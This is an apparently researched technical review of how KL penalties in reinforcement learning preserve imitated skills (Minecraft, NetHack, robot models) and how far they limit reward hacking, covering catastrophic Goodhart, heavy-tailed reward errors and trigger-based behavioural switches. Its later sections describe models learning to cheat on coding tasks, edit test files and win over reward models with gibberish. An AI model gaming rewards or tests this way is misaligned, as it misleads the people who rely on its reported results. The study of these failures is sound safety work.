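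The agent trained from the early-game model got past this obstacle. It made iron pickaxes in more than 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%. People given the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of episodes and collected diamonds in 15%, but they obtained the diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

### Was it forgetting?

Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, which Baker and colleagues attribute to forgetting. The imitator had trained on videos of people crafting pickaxes and smelting iron, so it probably had some latent ability to do both. But early in RL, the agent mostly practised chopping logs and crafting planks, and it lost the skills needed for later steps before it reached the situations where they would earn reward.

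The results fit this account, since the four items the agent learned to collect are exactly the ones the early-game model could already obtain before RL. But the researchers inferred the loss of the later skills from the stall. They could have measured it directly by giving the agent the materials for a pickaxe at various points in training and checking whether it still made one.

The two runs also differed in learning rate. The run without the penalty used 3 × 10⁻⁶, nearly seven times lower than the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵. This was the best of five rates that the researchers tried, so it was not an unfair handicap. At the usual rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs, which suggests that the penalty had a second function. Baker and colleagues suspect that it prevented overly large updates early in training, when the agent's estimates of future reward were still poor.

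The penalty also encouraged exploration. Many RL systems include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. VPT replaced this bonus with the penalty, so that when the agent had no reason to prefer one action over another, it would act like a person instead of at random. The run that started from a random policy had an entropy bonus, but none is listed for the run without the penalty, so that agent may have stalled partly because it had no incentive to explore.

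Optimizing for reward can also remove a useful habit before the agent discovers what it is for. Once a player has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the player then needs the table to make a stone pickaxe. RL could therefore remove the habit of taking the table along too early. A KL penalty would also counter this loss, even though the loss isn't forgetting.

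Baker and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost. But the difference between 4 and 25 points is unlikely to be chance, so we can be fairly confident that the penalty mattered. It is less clear how much of its benefit came from preventing forgetting.

### A penalty designed to fade

VPT's penalty is ρ · KL(π₀ ‖ π), where ρ is its weight. The imitator, π₀, comes first, whereas the penalty for language models puts the trained policy first. As the amber-light example showed, a penalty with the trained policy first is small when that policy merely stops doing something the imitator did now and then.

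A policy-first penalty also does much less to bring such behaviour back. Suppose the imitator opens the crafting menu 1% of the time in some situation, and RL reduces this to one time in a million. If the network gives each action a score and converts the scores to probabilities, the imitator-first penalty raises the neglected action's score in proportion to π₀(a) − π(a), which is about 0.01 here. The policy-first penalty's effect on the score is about a thousand times weaker, because it shrinks as the policy stops taking the action.

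Like the penalty used for language models, VPT's KL penalty compares the two policies only in situations that occur during RL, so it doesn't directly preserve an agent's ability to use a furnace until the agent reaches one. Until then, it can protect that skill only indirectly, by limiting how much the network changes in other situations and by keeping the agent trying the things people try, which gets it to the furnace sooner.

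The KL penalty's weight, ρ, starts at 0.2, and the algorithm multiplies it by 0.9995 after each iteration, so it halves about every 1,386 iterations. Baker and colleagues report roughly 4,000 iterations, which would leave a final weight of 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.027. That is 13.5% of the starting value, so the penalty would have been weak but still present. However, the batch settings in the same paper, if read as totals, imply about 68,000 iterations and a final weight of practically zero.

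With 4,000 iterations, each iteration covers about 350 episodes. The agent without a penalty stalled after about 100,000 episodes. By then, the penalty's weight in the other run had fallen only to about 0.17. The penalty was thus still close to full strength during the period when the agent trained without it was harmed.

Baker and colleagues used a fading penalty because no constant weight worked well. A high weight stopped the agent from optimizing the reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills. As the weight fades, the agent can eventually maximize reward, however far that moves it from the imitator. The penalty only had to preserve skills until reward could sustain them. For example, once the agent regularly smelts iron, the reward for iron maintains that skill.

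Nothing in this design protects the human way of playing, and the researchers measured the items the agent collected, not how closely it resembled people. They noticed that it learned efficient mining patterns and used old wooden pickaxes as furnace fuel. It rarely placed torches, although the researchers had included torches in the reward because they expected them to help light caves and keep enemies away. We can't call this a lost human habit without knowing how often the model trained only by imitation placed them.

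### Measuring forgetting directly

In their own experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues tested later skills throughout training, a measurement missing from VPT. They distinguish two causes of forgetting. In a "state coverage gap", as in the drawer example earlier, the initial policy has never learned the first part of the task. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the policy is reasonably good at every part but rarely reaches the later ones because of small errors. VPT is closer to the second case, since its imitation-trained model was trained on human play from all stages of the game but rarely got far.

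Their example of an imperfect cloning gap is NetHack, a game in which the player explores a large dungeon. The imitator had copied AutoAscend, a rule-based program, so this experiment tests how forgetting happens, not whether human conduct survives. The imitator scored over 5,000 points but seldom left the first level.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 5,218 |
| RL from a random start | 776 |
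| RL from the imitator | 647 |
| The same, with a penalty on changing important parameters | 3,976 |
| The same, with continued imitation on stored games | 7,610 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on the agent's own games | 10,588 |

Without a KL penalty, RL cut the imitator's score by 88%, leaving it below the score of an agent trained with RL from scratch. The same RL algorithm doubled the imitator's score when it included a KL penalty that, like VPT's, weakened over training.

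The KL penalty was the best remedy overall, but it did not protect every skill. The researchers saved games at the point where AutoAscend first reached Sokoban, a puzzle level where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and had their agents continue from there. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is valuable later. The agent with the KL penalty struggled to maintain this skill because its own games did not reach Sokoban early in training. Continued imitation of AutoAscend's games worked better because those games included the puzzle. VPT's penalty probably also protects a skill poorly when the agent's own games don't reach the situations that require it.

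Two further experiments tested state coverage gaps. The agents' initial skills came from earlier RL instead of imitation, but updates can overwrite either kind of skill. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that could already play from the seventh room onwards had to start from the first. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover once the agent reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, but did not return to its original level.

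In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt from a wall and push an object around a wall. It could already do the last two. Plain RL did no better than training from scratch, but an agent that also trained on stored examples of those two stages completed all four 80% of the time. After 100,000 steps of plain RL, the policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions for the final stage, yet its success rate there was zero. Evidently, partial forgetting can ruin a skill that depends on a long series of correct actions.

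The agent later relearned the final stage, but the probability it gave to the original solution's actions stayed below its earlier level, which suggests that it had found a different solution. A success rate measured only before and after training would not have shown this change.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When the familiar stages came first, the agent could earn reward from them immediately and forgot nothing, and plain RL did as well as the remedies or slightly better. The benefit of the earlier training shrank towards zero as more unfamiliar stages were placed before the familiar ones. Rehearsal kept nearly all of the benefit in every case, and the agent made progress with as few as 100 stored examples.

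Wołczyk and colleagues point out that preserving a poor policy can stop an agent from improving. They did not test models with more than a billion parameters or methods that train only a small part of a network, but recent work on robots covers both.

### Do large robot models forget less?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations, many of them by people controlling robots remotely. This imitation training can itself cause severe forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that imitation on robot data alone reduced a model's score on a visual understanding test from 88.87% to 0.04%.

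Early results for RL on these models were also discouraging. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that standard RL in simulation made a VLA model worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that noisy updates damaged what the model learned in pretraining.

By contrast, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found little forgetting when they trained vision-language-action models with RL on one simulated task after another, without returning to earlier tasks or using any method to preserve old skills. On average, success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points, and success on tasks outside the training sequence usually rose. This held for several models and benchmarks, and for a sequence of 30 tasks.

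The researchers then removed parts of the recipe to see which ones prevented forgetting. The recipe combines RL, a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Replacing RL with supervised fine-tuning raised forgetting from 0.3 to 78.7 points. Removing LoRA raised it to 40.9, and using a small network of 12 million parameters raised it to 11.4. The last figure understates the damage because the small network's average success rate ended at only 13%. In all three cases, success on tasks outside the sequence fell from over 50% to about 1% or less.

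Hu and colleagues explain how RL, large networks and LoRA each help preserve old skills. RL mainly changes the probabilities of actions the policy already takes, while supervised fine-tuning can force it towards actions it almost never took. In a large network, the updates for a new task overlap less with the parameters that matter for old tasks. LoRA seems to prevent a few layers from changing drastically.

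These findings can be reconciled with the earlier ones. Models trained with RL forgot heavily when LoRA was not used or the network was small, as the results from VPT and Wołczyk and colleagues would suggest. The tasks in each sequence also shared the same robot controls. In the main experiments, the models already succeeded more than half the time before RL, so, unlike the Minecraft agent, they did not need long practice before a latent skill became useful. The result may not extend to other kinds of model, since *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that vision-language models forgot severely when trained with RL on successive tasks.

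A KL penalty can speed up RL even where RL alone doesn't fail. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) applied a penalty like VPT's, with the imitator as the first argument of the KL divergence, to the VLA model OpenVLA. The penalty's weight stayed constant for 100,000 steps and then faded to zero by step 300,000. After a million steps, the model succeeded in 93% of familiar situations and 77% of unfamiliar ones. Plain RL had reached 75% and 64% by then, and needed two million steps to match the penalized model.

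Starting RL from the fine-tuned imitator's weights, without a KL penalty, gave 87% and 69%. As in AlphaStar's ablation, this helped less than penalizing divergence from the imitator during training. A constant penalty gave 86% and 75%, no improvement over one that faded. The study used only one benchmark and one or two runs per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Another approach is to freeze the imitator and train a separate, smaller network to correct its actions. The imitator then keeps everything it learned, although the corrections can still override it. In *VLaRL* (2026), a real robot with such corrections pushed unfamiliar blocks successfully in 23 of 40 trials, up from 16, and stacked unfamiliar cups in 25 of 40, up from 22. The gain in cup stacking is too small to mean much.

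*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design on real robots at the company Physical Intelligence. A small network receives the frozen model's proposed movement and is penalized in proportion to the squared distance between that movement and its own. In tests on plugging in an Ethernet cable, removing this penalty hurt performance more than removing any other component.

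The penalty in Xu and colleagues' system had a constant weight, but it did not stop the robot from developing a new technique. The original model often approached the port, backed off and tried again, while the RL-trained robot usually inserted the plug in one fluid motion. If the first attempt failed, it pressed and wiggled the connector, which did not appear in the human demonstrations. Half of its insertion attempts were faster than every demonstration. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li et al., 2026) also reports that a robot policy discovered patterns of action during RL that were absent from its earlier training.

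## Does a KL penalty keep imitated behaviour in place when the reward is wrong?

In the Minecraft and robot experiments, the KL penalty protected skills while the agent pursued a reward that roughly matched what its developers wanted. Developers of language models also use the penalty to guard against a faulty reward. Reward models overrate some bad answers and test suites pass some broken code, and they hope that a policy close to the imitator will rarely exploit such errors. The penalty does limit how often this happens, but the limit depends on how much reward an exploit earns, and for some kinds of error there is effectively no limit.

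### Where a penalized policy settles

The penalized objective, J(π) = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), has an exact solution. Write r(y) for the reward of output y, and define a new policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp[r(y)/β] / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp[r(y)/β] over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z, and putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

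J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. π* has the same form as the rule the Diplomacy agents used to choose their moves.

Z cancels when we compare two outputs. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with reward hacking in image generators, writes the result as a ratio:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

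In the earlier example, the imitator cheats on 0.1% of programming tasks, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while honest work earns 0.6. With the KL penalty added, the odds of cheating settle at (0.001/0.999) · exp(0.4/β).

| Price of one nat (β) | Cheating rate at the optimum | Divergence from the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.16 nats |
| 0.05 | 75% | 4.6 nats |
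| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 6.9 nats |

Halving the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.05 makes cheating the usual behaviour, because the odds of cheating grow exponentially with 1/β. The threshold is a β of about 0.058, but developers who don't know about the exploit can't calculate it. The same β can also be safe on some tasks and ineffective on others. If honest work on a very hard task earns nothing, the reward gap between cheating and honest work is 1, and the model cheats on 96% of attempts at a β of 0.1.

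The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters here. An imitator-first penalty like VPT's is good at preserving neglected skills but can be bad at suppressing rare bad behaviour. With a weight of 0.1, it would let cheating rise to 75%, compared with 5% for the policy-first version.

### Overoptimization curves

In practice nobody knows a reward model's errors in advance, so researchers have measured their effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reports the best-known measurements. The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored their responses.

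They did this in two ways, with RL and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)
- RL: R = d(a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

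Gao and colleagues also tried RL with KL penalties of different weights. At any given divergence from the starting policy, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but not measurably higher gold scores. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, so stopping an unpenalized run early would have given the same gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result from training Llama 3.1 8B against a judge model with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward in similar ways. The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits methods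 that train a policy directly on preference data.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much its developers know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the divergence allowed in nats, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence adds nothing to the bound. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1, this happens at about 13 nats. Data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

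It's less obvious why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. The true reward never falls in this case, so the measured declines must come from noise that has a different distribution or depends on the true reward.

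### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines noise with a different distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true utility and X is the error.

Their results depend on how quickly the probability that a value exceeds t falls as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, so extreme values are not exponentially rarer than ordinary ones. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. The first four theorems follow.

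- **Theorem 1.** Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P ‖ Q) < ε.
- **Theorem 2.** If Q is light-tailed, a limited divergence allows only a limited mean, and the gain in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does.
- **Theorem 3.** The first theorem carries over to language models. If the imitator's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward above M and an average divergence per token below ε.
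- **Theorem 4.** Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Then the average utility of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs the distribution P by choosing a high threshold t, raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, and scaling down the other probabilities to compensate. Values above the threshold are larger than t, so the mean rises by at least about (c/t) · t = c. If the original probability of exceeding t was q, the divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/q). For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. As t increases, the divergence therefore approaches zero while the mean still rises by at least about c, which can be any number.

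Theorem 3 holds because a language model's reward depends only on the finished text. We can reweight whole texts according to their reward, as in Theorem 1, and then find the next-token probabilities that generate texts with the reweighted probabilities.

Together these results imply what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If utility is light-tailed but errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the imitator. By Theorem 2, their average utility is almost the same as the imitator's, so training can greatly increase reward without meaningfully improving utility.

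The closed-form optimum helps to explain why Theorem 4 is so much more favourable. Its factor exp[(V + X)/β] equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If the error X is independent of the utility V, the second factor is also independent of V, so the policy favours useful outputs exactly as it would under a perfect reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β, and the penalized objective has no optimum.

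### A worked example

Suppose that, for every t above 1, the reward of an imitator's output exceeds t with probability t⁻². This is a Pareto distribution with mean 2. One output in a trillion has a reward above a million, and the average reward of such outputs is two million.

Now let a policy produce such outputs once in 100,000 episodes and otherwise behave like the imitator. They contribute 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the average reward, which rises from 2 to about 22. The divergence is

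10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015 nats

With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty for gaining 20 units of reward is 0.000015 units. With a threshold of a billion, the same gain requires a KL divergence of 0.0000002 nats.

Raising the mean of an exponential distribution from 1 to 21 requires a KL divergence of at least 20 − ln 21, or about 17 nats. An exponential distribution with a mean of 21 achieves this minimum. These 17 nats are more than 100,000 times the divergence needed for the same gain of 20 in the Pareto case.

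The policy in the Pareto example keeps the imitator's behaviour in 99,999 episodes out of 100,000, so its imitated conduct is intact by almost any measure. But testers would need about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one exception, and a service that handles ten million requests a day would produce about a hundred exceptions daily.

The theorems do not show how bad those outputs are. If utility is light-tailed, the outputs can't change average utility much. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, notes that nothing is guaranteed if utility is itself heavy-tailed, and that average utility could even go to minus infinity. The heavy-tailed case seems more relevant to an agent that can delete a database or send money.

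### Would training find such a policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that such policies exist, but not that RL will find them. As with rare cheating, the policy has to sample the behaviour first, and at a probability of 10⁻¹² that takes a trillion attempts on average. Kwa and colleagues themselves think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training, in which case utility may grow too.

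They are less optimistic about training that caps the divergence or adjusts β to hold it near a target, as some RLHF systems do. They imagine an AI that can adjust three things: the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. At a fixed divergence, it gets more reward by making the hacks more extreme and offsetting the added divergence with lower quality or fewer hacks. Once the hacks supply most of the reward, giving up some quality reduces the total very little. This is plausible, but it assumes that training can adjust the three separately.

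A policy can also reach an extreme behaviour in small steps. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but contained "the" more often than usual. Later, "the" dominated the responses and the reward passed a billion. Presumably each extra "the" raised the reward, so the policy didn't have to find the extreme case by luck. The researchers designed the error to cause this failure, and they point out that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

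Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran a cleaner test of the tail itself. They raised a proxy's scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. This leaves the ranking of any two responses unchanged and makes only the extremes more extreme. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty with β at 1. With the transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A proxy's ranking accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether a KL penalty will work with it. (The collapse did not occur with a Rényi penalty, which charges more for large increases in an output's probability.)

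### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The result for Llama's texts matters more because people use reward models to score text from language models.

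A sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about outputs that occur one time in a million, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with an optimizer designed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, and Llama assigns it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, but its average reward would be only about 0.026 higher. With the same divergence, a policy could always pick from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

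(The arithmetic in the paper contains a slip. The printed formula subtracts a base reward of 0.3329, which would give a gain of 0.019, whereas the printed gain of 0.0257 is right only if the base reward was −0.3329. The conclusion is the same either way.)

Whether a KL penalty prevents an exploit depends on how much reward the exploit brings per nat of KL divergence. The best sequence found for Starling brings about 0.002, compared with about 130,000 in the Pareto example. A strange input with a high score is therefore no threat to a penalized policy if the imitator would almost never write it. However, the test covers only one reward model and one search method, and the researchers acknowledge that a better search might find something worse.

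In most later measurements, reward scores also have light tails under ordinary conditions. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a truncated normal distribution for a range of prompts and models. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

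These estimates deserve some caution, because measures of tail heaviness can change with the sample size and the scale of the scores. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the tails of toxicity scores using an index that is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. Scores between 0 and 1 also looked very heavy-tailed, with an index around 1, but their tails were light when Zhou converted them to log-odds. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in the index takes at least 31,400 prompts. Kwa and colleagues' samples of 16,000 and 30,000 were large enough to rule out very heavy tails in the range they covered, but they did not check how stable their estimates were.

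A more serious problem is that RL changes which outputs the reward model scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) shows that a model trained by RL can find nonsense that a leading reward model scores above good answers. When Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this attack with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. As KL divergence increased, the score from the targeted reward model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack was artificial, since it gave the reward model raw tokens without the prompt. But it suggests that the reward tail measured on the imitator's outputs may not match the tail for the outputs that a long RL run reaches.

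### Errors that depend on quality

Theorem 4 assumes both light tails and error that is independent of utility. The independence assumption is probably less likely to hold in practice. If reward models are light-tailed, independent errors would never make the gold score fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors behind the curves Gao and colleagues measured were larger on worse outputs.

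They give an example to show how little it takes. Let utility follow a standard normal distribution. Outputs with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of utility. But very high rewards now come almost entirely from middling outputs with lucky errors, since truly excellent outputs are much rarer. Selecting for ever-higher reward leaves utility stuck. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least luck, but the point stands.)

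Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the cases for best-of-n sampling when utility has an upper limit. With independent error, the outcome as n grows depends on the tail of the error:

- Normal error: utility keeps improving towards its maximum.
- Laplace error, which has exponential tails: utility rises to a plateau.
- Heavy-tailed error: utility falls back to the average of a random output.

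If the reward's error is normally distributed but varies most for the worst outputs, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which utility only returns to its starting point.

Their data from real reward models suggest that such failures are uncommon but do happen. They tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks with objectively correct answers, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 pairs of model and benchmark, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. All six involved the same coding benchmark. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one Kwa and colleagues tested, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Best-of-32 selection has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the imitator, so a tight limit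 on divergence would not have helped.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that in highly ranked reward models, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Wrong answers can then dominate among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones optimization selects. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that the outcome depends on how error and goal are coupled as well as on how heavy the tails are.

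### Rewards of 0 or 1

A limit on the reward removes the strict form of catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a divergence of K nats can change their average by at most √(K/2), so the 0.00015 nats of the Pareto example could raise the average by less than 0.01. Clipping a reward model's scores imposes such a limit, though Kwa and colleagues note that it can introduce new errors. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

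RLVR rewards are usually 0 or 1, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the checker can still accept answers it should reject. In the closed-form optimum, every accepted answer is weighted by the same factor, exp(1/β). RL therefore makes accepted answers more common as a group but keeps their relative proportions the same as in the imitator.

The effect on honesty depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the imitator cheats on 0.1% of attempts, and cheating always passes. If it also solves the task honestly 30% of the time, cheating makes up 0.3% of its passes, and optimization leaves this share unchanged for any β. If it solves the task honestly only 0.01% of the time, cheating makes up 91% of its passes. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy passes this harder task 96% of the time, mostly by cheating. So a model that accurately imitates people who seldom cheat can learn to cheat routinely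 on tasks it can't otherwise do.

Training may not reach this optimum, and it can leave cheating more or less common than the formula predicts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a network small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and the checker accepted one wrong answer to each as well as the correct one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before RL, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems.

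When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, RL cut this share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. With GRPO, the share fell by 10 points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and rose by 66 points when a single wrong answer worked on all of them.

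This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on all of them, and a rejection makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether problems had a wrong answer in common.

They suggest this may explain why studies of reward hacking have conflicting results. Exploiting a flaw in one problem's tests helps only with that problem, whereas editing the test file, as the models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment learned to do, works on every problem. They have not tested the idea on full-sized language models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives it some support. In its simulations, policies started with the same pass rate and the same share of hacks, but whether and when hacking took over depended on how updates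 against rejected answers carried over to other answers.

A KL penalty pulls training back towards the closed-form optimum, and so towards the imitator's mix of right and wrong answers. This helps if training would otherwise have amplified the wrong answers. It did harm in the case where each wrong answer worked on only one problem. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers among those accepted back up to the imitator's level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead steers training towards policies for which the reward is more accurate, whether or not those policies are close to the imitator.

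## What if the imitator is itself a poor guide to what people would do?

A KL penalty measures a policy's distance from the imitator, which only predicts what people would do, so a policy can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people. Suppose a programmer never cheats, but an imitator trained on the programmer's work gives cheating a probability of 0.1%. A policy that also cheats 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the programmer. The imitator is still good by the usual standard, because imitation learning in effect minimizes KL(person ‖ imitator), which is only 0.001 nats here.

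In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable optimizer can turn small errors in the imitator's predictions of what people would do into a complete change of behaviour.

### Why a careful predictor leaves room for bad behaviour

The argument concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator. It averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how a person chooses actions, giving more weight to hypotheses that predict well.

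If an imitator has watched an accountant pay invoices in euros for ten years, one hypothesis is that the accountant always pays the supplier. Another is that the accountant pays the supplier until the first invoice in Icelandic krónur arrives, and from then on sends all the money to a single account. Both fit the ten years equally well, so the data cannot have changed their relative weights, and the second has less weight only because it is more complicated.

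Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction whose hypotheses are all the rules that a computer program can express. A rule whose program is ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Let ξ be an imitator of this kind, h the history so far, U the agent's utility function, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Their main theorem is that for any value v below the best achievable, some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

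KL(π ‖ ξ) < [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d] · ln 2

where K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognizes the item in brackets. The constant d covers the code that searches for a good policy, and the third term tells the search when to stop. (The paper prints a division by ln 2. Its proof supports the multiplication shown here, which gives a tighter limit.)

The proof adds an instruction like the krónur clause to every program the imitator considers. Once E has happened, the altered program searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged when it does. The altered programs then hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and a policy that does what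 they predict diverges from the imitator by at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

This limit depends neither on how the person would behave after E nor on how long the agent goes on acting. The divergence is summed over the agent's remaining life, so the agent is penalized only once for switching to the new behaviour. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the switch would add at most 693 nats. That is a lot for a single response, but over a million actions it averages 0.0007 nats per action. With a β of 0.1, 693 nats is a penalty of 69 units of reward, which an agent that earns 0.4 more per task by cheating would recover after 174 tasks.

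More training data hardly helps. Simple events tend to have happened already in a larger dataset, so the next new event takes longer to describe, and this is the only way the extra data matters. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur, meaning the length of its shortest description, grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

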